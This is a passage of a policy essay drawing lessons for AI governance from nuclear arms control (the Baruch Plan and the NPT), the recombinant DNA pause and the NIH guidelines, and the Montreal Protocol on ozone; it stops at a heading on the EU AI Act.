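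The American plans put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union. In the chapter on the transition, reproduced by Atomic Archive, the consultants reassured readers that the United States would have atomic facilities on its own soil throughout, and so would be well placed if the plan collapsed. The Soviet Union would already have opened its territory to surveyors. Wallace compared this to asking the Russians to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. Soviet officials also had reason to fear that inspectors would identify targets, because several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it acquired the bomb.

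Gromyko's plan put the early risk on the United States. The Americans would have destroyed their weapons within three months, before anyone had agreed how to check for a Soviet bomb program, which Stalin already had.

The consultants had recognised the problem but left it to the negotiators, arguing that the timetable would decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. The distinction was reasonable, but acceptance turned out to be the difficult part. There may have been no timetable that both governments could accept, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed more Soviet military secrets than Stalin would allow. Any US–China agreement on AI would face the same trade-off if checking it required access to the other country's data centres.

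### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the failure had more than enough causes. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He committed fully to building a bomb after August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

The terms the United States offered were a second cause of the plan's failure. Many American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Groves doubted that the Soviet Union could extract enough uranium from its poor ores, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If American officials had expected a close race, they might have offered more in 1946.

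Secrecy harmed the policy in less obvious ways. Serious planning for international control hardly began before Hiroshima, because so few people knew about the bomb. In January 1946 military planners assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the United States had about seven. Haste and confusion made matters worse. Several parts of the government competed to make policy, and Baruch chose advisers who knew little about atomic energy.

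Secrecy and haste partly explain why the American proposal was poor, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better-prepared one would have succeeded. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally strong countries or a Soviet leadership willing to accept a junior role. But there is less evidence on Soviet thinking than on American thinking, and it is hard to separate the effect of Soviet aims from that of American terms. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin's refusal was partly a response to what he expected from Washington, and nobody can tell how he would have responded to a more generous offer.

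One of the study's more encouraging lessons for AI is that a frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable. Within a year of Hiroshima, official American policy was that an international body should run the most dangerous part of a new industry. Scientists gave the idea much of its credibility, and some hard-headed officials supported it too. But many of these officials wanted a deal only if their own country made no real sacrifice, and they dropped the idea once the Soviet Union objected. Expert advice also had limits. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union and believed he had been well received, but he had instead raised suspicions that he might be a security risk.

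### Partial control, a decade and more later

The two superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then no government was seriously proposing that an international body own the world's dangerous plants.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a much smaller role than the Authority would have had. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects civilian facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, but countries keep their plants. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made these inspections compulsory for nearly all its members. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The five countries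 that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but agreed to pursue disarmament, and all members were to share in peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 parties.

The NPT relies on inspection, which the consultants of 1946 had called inadequate. It has done better than they would have predicted, probably because it requires less. They wanted a system that would bind the great powers, whose rivalry was the main danger. The NPT lets those powers keep their weapons, and its inspections mostly cover countries with weaker reasons to build a bomb. In Collingridge's terms, this was late control, and it required a major concession, since governments had to accept the existing arsenals to limit the spread of weapons.

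Forecasts from before the treaty suggest that it helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Five countries had tested a weapon by 1970. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and most experts believe Israel also had weapons by then, which would make seven. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the United States and Russia held 90% of them.

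The treaty does not explain the whole difference between the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and the twenty Kennedy spoke of. He was warning of what might happen if governments did nothing, not making a careful projection. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own. Still, *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty has worked least well where a government was determined to have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

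### Reviews that end without agreement

NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. Since a final document needs unanimous approval, every member has in effect the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the members last agreed on one in 2010. The reviews in 2015 and 2022 failed, as did the one that ended in New York on 22 May 2026. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) points out that three consecutive reviews had never failed before.

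The immediate cause of the 2026 review conference's failure to reach consensus was a dispute about Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, the conference's president, went through four drafts in search of a compromise. By the last draft, a long passage on Iran's nuclear activities had shrunk to a paragraph stating that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons, and even that remained in dispute. The drafters also cut references to the urgency of disarmament, to a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Viet did not ask the conference to decide on the text.

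The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) instead attributed the failure to references to Iran that the United States insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. That complaint goes back to the treaty's original bargain. Most of the countries that gave up the option of building a bomb have kept their side of it but cannot make the five do the same.

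Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Legally, however, the treaty stays in force whether or not a review succeeds. This is an advantage over a sunset clause, under which the same deadlock would have ended the treaty in 2015, but it also lets members fail at every review without having to change anything. Amending the text is harder still, since all five nuclear powers must agree, and the members have never done it. Governments have instead tightened inspections through separate agreements. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while a member of the treaty, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that choose to sign it.

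### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear control depends on materials being hard to produce and fairly easy to trace. A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Inspectors could count these, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. Businesses also use AI across much of the ordinary economy, so strict controls would disrupt far more of them than controls on uranium did.

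Even so, detectable activity is found only if someone is looking for it. Many American officials in the 1940s were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and the 1949 test surprised most of the government's analysts.

The danger was also easier to see in 1946. Photographs of two ruined cities had shown why control was needed, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks of AI as subtler and more dependent on theory. They also observe that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack. The superpowers could safely stop adding weapons at that point, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

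AI may in some respects be easier to govern than atomic energy was, because the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's powers do, and their political and economic systems were less compatible.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so Truman could offer to hand over American bomb plants. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a president making a similar offer today would first need the legal power to bind those companies, and would have to use it over their investors' objections.

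## Recombinant DNA: a voluntary pause and rules that were loosened

In July 1974, eleven scientists in the United States asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that no government had restricted. The experiments used recombinant DNA, a technique about two years old. Researchers had learned to cut a gene out of one organism, join it to a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the foreign gene each time it divided. Control of atomic energy had depended on two hostile governments, but in this case the scientists doing the work asked for restraint themselves, before the technique had hurt anyone.

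### The letter and the meeting

Participants at a 1973 scientific conference had voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University, and its members wrote the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They were worried partly about the host bacterium, *Escherichia coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread widely.

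They proposed deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research. As a way out of the pause, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds medical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that many scientists protested but describes the pause as "universally observed".

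The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. One participant, Alexander Capron, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that the others were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". James Watson, who had signed the letter, by then thought there was no danger. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) says Watson heckled that nobody could measure the risks.

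The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should resume, behind barriers matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* called for protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk and expected to move them "upward or downward" later. They ruled out a few for the time being, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also warned that serious problems might arise later, when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale.

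### How the 1976 guidelines worked

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They gave each permitted experiment two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

Laboratories' physical containment ratings ran from P1 to P4. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compares a P1 laboratory to the microbiology laboratory in any hospital. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward, so germs were less likely to drift out. Scientists in a P4 laboratory worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

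Biological containment, an idea that came out of Asilomar, meant using organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or the DNA carrying the foreign gene, for instance by making the bacterium depend on a nutrient that is scarce in nature. NIH required that the inserted DNA have at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 systems had to meet the same standard in animal tests as well as laboratory tests.

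*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) assumes that a laboratory accident might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 EK2 bacteria escaped, each with a 10⁻⁸ chance of survival, foreign DNA would survive in about one such accident in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture contain roughly 10¹³ bacteria, and if all of them escaped, about 100,000 would survive. This helps explain why the guidelines banned cultures of more than 10 litres when the product was known to be harmful, unless the committee made an exception.

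The required containment rose as the source of the DNA became more closely related to humans, because such DNA was more likely to carry viruses that infect people or to produce proteins that affect them. These were the basic requirements for experiments with unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA in *E. coli* K-12:

| Source of the inserted DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
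| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The guidelines therefore let researchers using primate DNA make up for a weaker laboratory barrier with a stronger biological one. By January 1977, however, NIH had certified only three EK2 combinations and nobody had submitted an EK3 system, so some experiments that the guidelines allowed were still on hold.

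The drafters wrote that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known for certain, and they promised to review the guidelines at least once a year.

### How NIH loosened the rules

The most important evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. The experts there agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. That removed the main reason for strict containment in most experiments. NIH published new drafts of its guidelines in September 1977 and July 1978, explained why it had accepted or rejected each suggested change, and held a public hearing. In December 1978, 18 months after the workshop, it issued revised guidelines that generally lowered the required containment and exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous.

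Later changes came faster because the 1978 revision included a procedure for making them. Anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published it at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public and voted, and the NIH director made the final decision. Talbot writes that NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. Because the guidelines were conditions on research money, no legislature had to vote on them.

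*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main steps NIH took to loosen its rules. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and let many researchers notify a local safety committee instead of NIH. It relaxed the requirements again in November. In July 1981, it exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts altogether.

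These later steps are harder to match to particular findings. NIH was paying for experiments to measure the risks, and Talbot, himself an NIH official, says the experiments supplied part of the scientific support for the changes. But the 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, so the views of the people who administered the rules also mattered.

The committee loosened the rules but did not make them voluntary. In April 1981 it considered a proposal from Allen Campbell and David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group objected. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative by Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of some experiments.

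All the major revisions after 1976 loosened the rules. Researchers stood to benefit from looser rules and could propose amendments themselves, so nobody knows whether the committee would have tightened the rules as quickly if the evidence had shown greater risk.

### Why researchers complied

Cernea Clark (2025) points out in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a few laboratories in the world could do this work in 1975. In such a small field, a scientist who broke the pause would have struggled to publish the results without colleagues noticing.

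NIH could enforce the guidelines through its funding. Its staff could award a grant for recombinant DNA research only if the project followed them, and each institution had to certify its facilities and training every year. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same conditions on the researchers they funded.

Scientists also feared harsher rules from the federal government, and Cobb thinks this is why those at Asilomar accepted restrictions. The fear was reasonable. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, with proposals ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete halt. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month stop to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed seven residents to study the matter, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom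 knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with a few additions.

A little money was at stake even at first. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, had helped invent the technique, and Cernea Clark notes that they applied for a patent on it that same year. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before Asilomar. Cobb argues that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

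### When companies arrived

Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant DNA. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that inventors could patent living organisms they had engineered. The case concerned a bacterium that breaks down oil. Four months later Genentech sold shares to the public for the first time, and the price more than doubled within an hour.

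The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977, a committee of federal agencies recommended that Congress extend them to industry, but none of the bills to do so reached the floor of either chamber. A narrower bill in 1980 would have required companies and other institutions outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, but it also failed. A few places, including New York State and Maryland, passed their own laws.

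NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead. From January 1980 they could register experiments and have NIH check the membership of their safety committees, while NIH protected their trade secrets. Talbot counted 51 companies with registered committees. Companies also asked to exceed 10 litres when making insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH gave permission after a review. Johnson reports that most of industry chose to comply. But the scheme covered only the companies that joined, and NIH could not penalise the others. AI companies' voluntary policies share this weakness.

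NIH's lack of authority over industry probably mattered less than it might have, because by the time companies wanted to grow engineered bacteria in large tanks, the Falmouth workshop had already given them and NIH good reason to think that the usual host was safe. If the evidence had been alarming, NIH would have needed that authority, which Congress had declined to create.

### Exaggerated fears and missing subjects

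Talbot wrote in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard after more than ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories. Some scientists conclude that the pause and the guidelines disrupted research for nothing. According to Cernea Clark, this is one of three competing accounts of Asilomar that the historian Luis Campos described in 2025. In the second, Asilomar is a model of responsible self-government, and in the third, an elite used it to escape outside regulation.

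The safety record stayed clean as NIH relaxed the rules, which suggests that the risk from ordinary experiments had been low all along. A clean record under strict rules alone would have been weaker evidence, because the rules might have been preventing accidents. The low risk does not make the original caution a mistake, since the scientists of 1974 had almost no data and the pause lasted about seven months. The guidelines delayed some experiments for longer, but NIH could correct them far more easily than Congress could have repealed a statute.

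The complaint that scientists set the agenda is harder to answer, because they focused on laboratory accidents and left out weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have largely settled that question. But the Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In June 1982 NIH's committee again decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the treaty already covered it. A clause in American grant conditions would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, but the decision left the matter to a treaty with no inspectors.

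Broader ethical questions and the public were also largely absent. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that scientists keep treating the public as an audience for their responsibility and rarely let it help decide what responsibility means. NIH did respond to such criticism. It added two non-scientists to its committee in 1976, and from 1978 at least six of the 25 voting members had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee also had to include two people from outside the institution. By then, though, scientists had chosen the basic approach.

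### What the 2025 meeting said about AI

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary. They included artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups, and discussed weapons and AI as well as laboratory safety. This wider agenda made agreement harder. The meeting led to 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of participants. Making Science Public contrasts these entreaties, which call on others to act but commit nobody, with the 1975 statement, in which scientists bound themselves and so gave NIH a commitment it could turn into rules.

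The discussions of AI concerned its use in biology. Rice University reports that one working group wanted rules that adapt over time and differ by stage, from accessing data to making and deploying molecules. Another considered Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left known human viruses out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had put such data back and posted the altered model online. Participants proposed access levels modelled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the first Asilomar meeting, but said that access levels alone would not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, the entreaty on this subject, Bromberg adds that many of the proposed safeguards do not exist yet or lack adequate testing.

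The weakened bacteria of 1976 were also a safeguard built into the technology, and a researcher could have evaded it by using a hardier strain. That would have put the laboratory's funding at risk, but someone who downloads an AI model needs no grant to modify it.

Cobb, who took part in the 2025 meeting, argues that people must debate a technology before it becomes commercial. In his view, large financial interests have already made it too late to restrict AI much until its harms become overwhelming. The history of recombinant DNA only partly supports him, because Congress failed in 1977 to extend the guidelines to industry, five years before the first drug made with the technique went on sale. Its members could not agree on what the law should contain.

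## The ozone treaty: rules designed to be revised

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 began with a modest rule and later tightened it, unlike the American biologists, who loosened their strict initial rules. The treaty limits chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers had used them since the 1930s because they don't burn or poison people, and by the 1970s refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans depended on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen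 atom, and can then attack another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of them. In Collingridge's terms, control would come late, because industry had been building products around CFCs for forty years before anyone suspected they were harmful.

In the 1980s, scientists still disagreed about the size of the danger. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it lowered that estimate to 2–4%. A year later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which nobody had predicted. When governments signed the Protocol, researchers had not yet settled whether CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss.

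### What governments agreed in 1987

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) originally required developed countries to hold their consumption of the five main CFCs at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. For halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze.

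The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each chemical by how much ozone a tonne destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8. Its weighted total would be 100 + 40 = 140 tonnes, and a 50% cut would lower that to 70. The country could halve its use of both chemicals, or give up CFC-113 and keep 70 tonnes of CFC-11. Governments could therefore start with whichever uses were cheapest to replace.

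Members could cancel even the 50% cut by a two-thirds majority representing two-thirds of their combined consumption. An earlier draft from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had required only half of consumption, so the final text made cancelling harder. If members deadlocked, the cut would have stayed in force, whereas a sunset clause would have ended it.

### From expert report to binding change

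Since 1990, members have had to reassess the controls at least every four years. At least a year before each reassessment, they convene panels of experts in science, environmental effects, technology and economics, who have a year to report. The next step depends on what members want to change.

An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical that the treaty already covers. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and Article 2 requires members to make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. The 1987 rule required two-thirds of the members present and voting, representing at least half of total consumption. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by any parliament. It normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. Like the European Commission's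 power to amend parts of the AI Act, this procedure allows technical updates without reopening the whole law.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The first voting rule favoured rich countries because any group with more than half of total consumption could block an adjustment, and rich countries used most of the CFCs. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with two separate majorities, one of developing countries and one of all the others, so either group could block a change but no single country could. If 150 developing and 45 other countries voted, an adjustment would need 130 of the 195 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 23 from the others.

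The ozone treaty's members have never voted. UNEP's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) warned that a contested committee seat might force the first vote under the treaty. Members filled the seat by acclamation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Unlike a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a country that holds out against a large majority on ozone can expect to lose if a vote is called, so it has a reason to compromise. This probably helps explain why the ozone reviews have produced more than the NPT's, although the ozone treaty's members also had less to disagree about.

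### London, Copenhagen and Kigali

Members tightened the rules in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The later text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) includes the Copenhagen schedule for CFCs. The dates below apply to developed countries, with exceptions for essential uses.

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
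|---|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | 50% cut from July 1998 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |

In a little over five years, governments replaced a 50% cut with a complete phase-out that began more than two years earlier than the cut would have. The date for methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent, moved furthest. The London Amendment allowed it until 2005 but required members to review in 1992 whether they could go faster. They brought the date forward by nine years.

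The London meeting also shows how much time ratification takes. Its adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment from the same meeting, which had to be ratified, did not take effect until August 1992.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 dealt with a problem the treaty had helped to cause. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs partly with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment aims to cut HFCs by 80–85% by 2047, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. It set no date for phasing them out and left the CFC dates unchanged.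 The amendment took effect in January 2019, but 22 of the 198 members had still not ratified it in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

The quick procedure suited CFCs because governments were revising their rules as they learned more about chemicals that stayed the same. New chemicals such as HFCs had to go through the slower procedure. The Protocol is therefore a better answer to the Collingridge dilemma than to the pacing problem. Four years would also be a long time between reviews of AI, because at METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that AI can do would grow about 10,000-fold.

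### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs under the name Freon, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It disputed Molina and Rowland's theory, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It also began looking for substitutes. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the threat of wider regulation then receded, and around 1980 DuPont largely stopped this research. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay extra. In 1980 American producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against further controls.

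DuPont's position changed in two steps. In September 1986 it supported an international limit on CFCs but still opposed a phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three US senators to stop production, arguing that the science did not justify it. On 15 March, a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that the evidence strongly implicated CFCs in the Antarctic losses. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

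Industry may have changed its position because regulation created a market for substitutes. No company could sell many of them while cheaper CFCs remained legal, and a binding timetable let every producer know when demand for the old chemicals would shrink. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute, makes this argument in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10*. DuPont's history supports it, since the company cut back its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed it when regulation seemed likely again. In 1986 DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

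The other explanation is that possible substitutes were already known, which made regulation acceptable or even attractive to the companies likely to make them. DuPont had identified promising substitutes in the 1970s. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a phase-out would move customers to more expensive products, a market DuPont hoped to lead. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans suspected a commercial motive behind American support for controls. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that DuPont had treated regulation as a business strategy.

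These explanations are compatible. DuPont knew of chemicals that might work, but in 1987 it still had to finish safety tests and build factories, and it had little reason to pay for either without a rule. Governments might have hesitated to legislate if chemists had found no candidates. The idea of a decisive secret lead has less support, because the British company ICI began commercial production of HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, in 1990, at about the same time as DuPont. Neither explanation fully accounts for DuPont's reversal in March 1988, when governments had already signed the treaty and substitutes were hardly closer than three weeks earlier. New scientific findings had made stricter rules more likely and DuPont's 1975 promise harder to ignore.

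### Trade limits and money

Article 4 removed much of the advantage a country could have gained by staying outside the treaty and selling CFCs to everyone else. It required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, were to follow. The London Amendment also banned exports to non-members. It treated a country as a non-member for any chemical whose controls that country had not accepted, so a country that refused to ratify an amendment could lose its trade in the chemicals the amendment controlled. A country that met the limits without joining could still get permission to trade.

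Members have rarely punished one another. They first suspended a member's trading rights in November 2025, when they stopped trade in HCFCs with North Korea.

Developing countries also needed help to comply. The 1987 text gave those with low consumption of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to meet the limits and a vague promise of help. At the London meeting, members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to convert its equipment to use a new chemical, the Fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory's ordinary running costs. A developing country can also report that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until members have met to consider the case. The NPT gives countries without nuclear weapons no comparable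 protection if the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

The Fund's budget for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's experts estimated that $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion would be needed for 2027–2029, but in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The United States and Australia had argued that the previous budget far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the large remainder gives that argument some support.

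### What has happened to the ozone layer

By the time of the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned chemicals. That assessment is still the latest complete edition, as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the next. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

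The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes much of the growth to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds around the pole. The 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of the harmful chemicals had still been as high as in 2000.

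One of the London revisions also left a gap by excluding chemicals that factories use up as feedstock, or raw material for other products. Experts had estimated that only 0.5% would escape and expected this use to decline. A study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6% escaping. At current rates, this could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. In November 2025, members postponed a decision on feedstocks.

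### Conditions that helped

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to persuade and few factories to watch. Scientists could measure both ozone loss and the chemicals in the air, which helped with enforcement. In 2018 they found that CFC-11 emissions were rising although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Replacement chemicals let people keep their refrigerators. Few companies build frontier AI either, but no instrument measures its harm as directly, and governments could not offer businesses a harmless substitute.

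Members of the same treaty have never limited nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone. At a meeting in July 2026, one delegate said its emissions were now equivalent to those of all the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals combined. Lesotho proposed further study of the gas at the same meeting, then withdrew the proposal. Much of the nitrous oxide from human activity comes from fertilised soil and manure on many millions of farms, and crops need nitrogen to grow.

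## The European Union's AI Act

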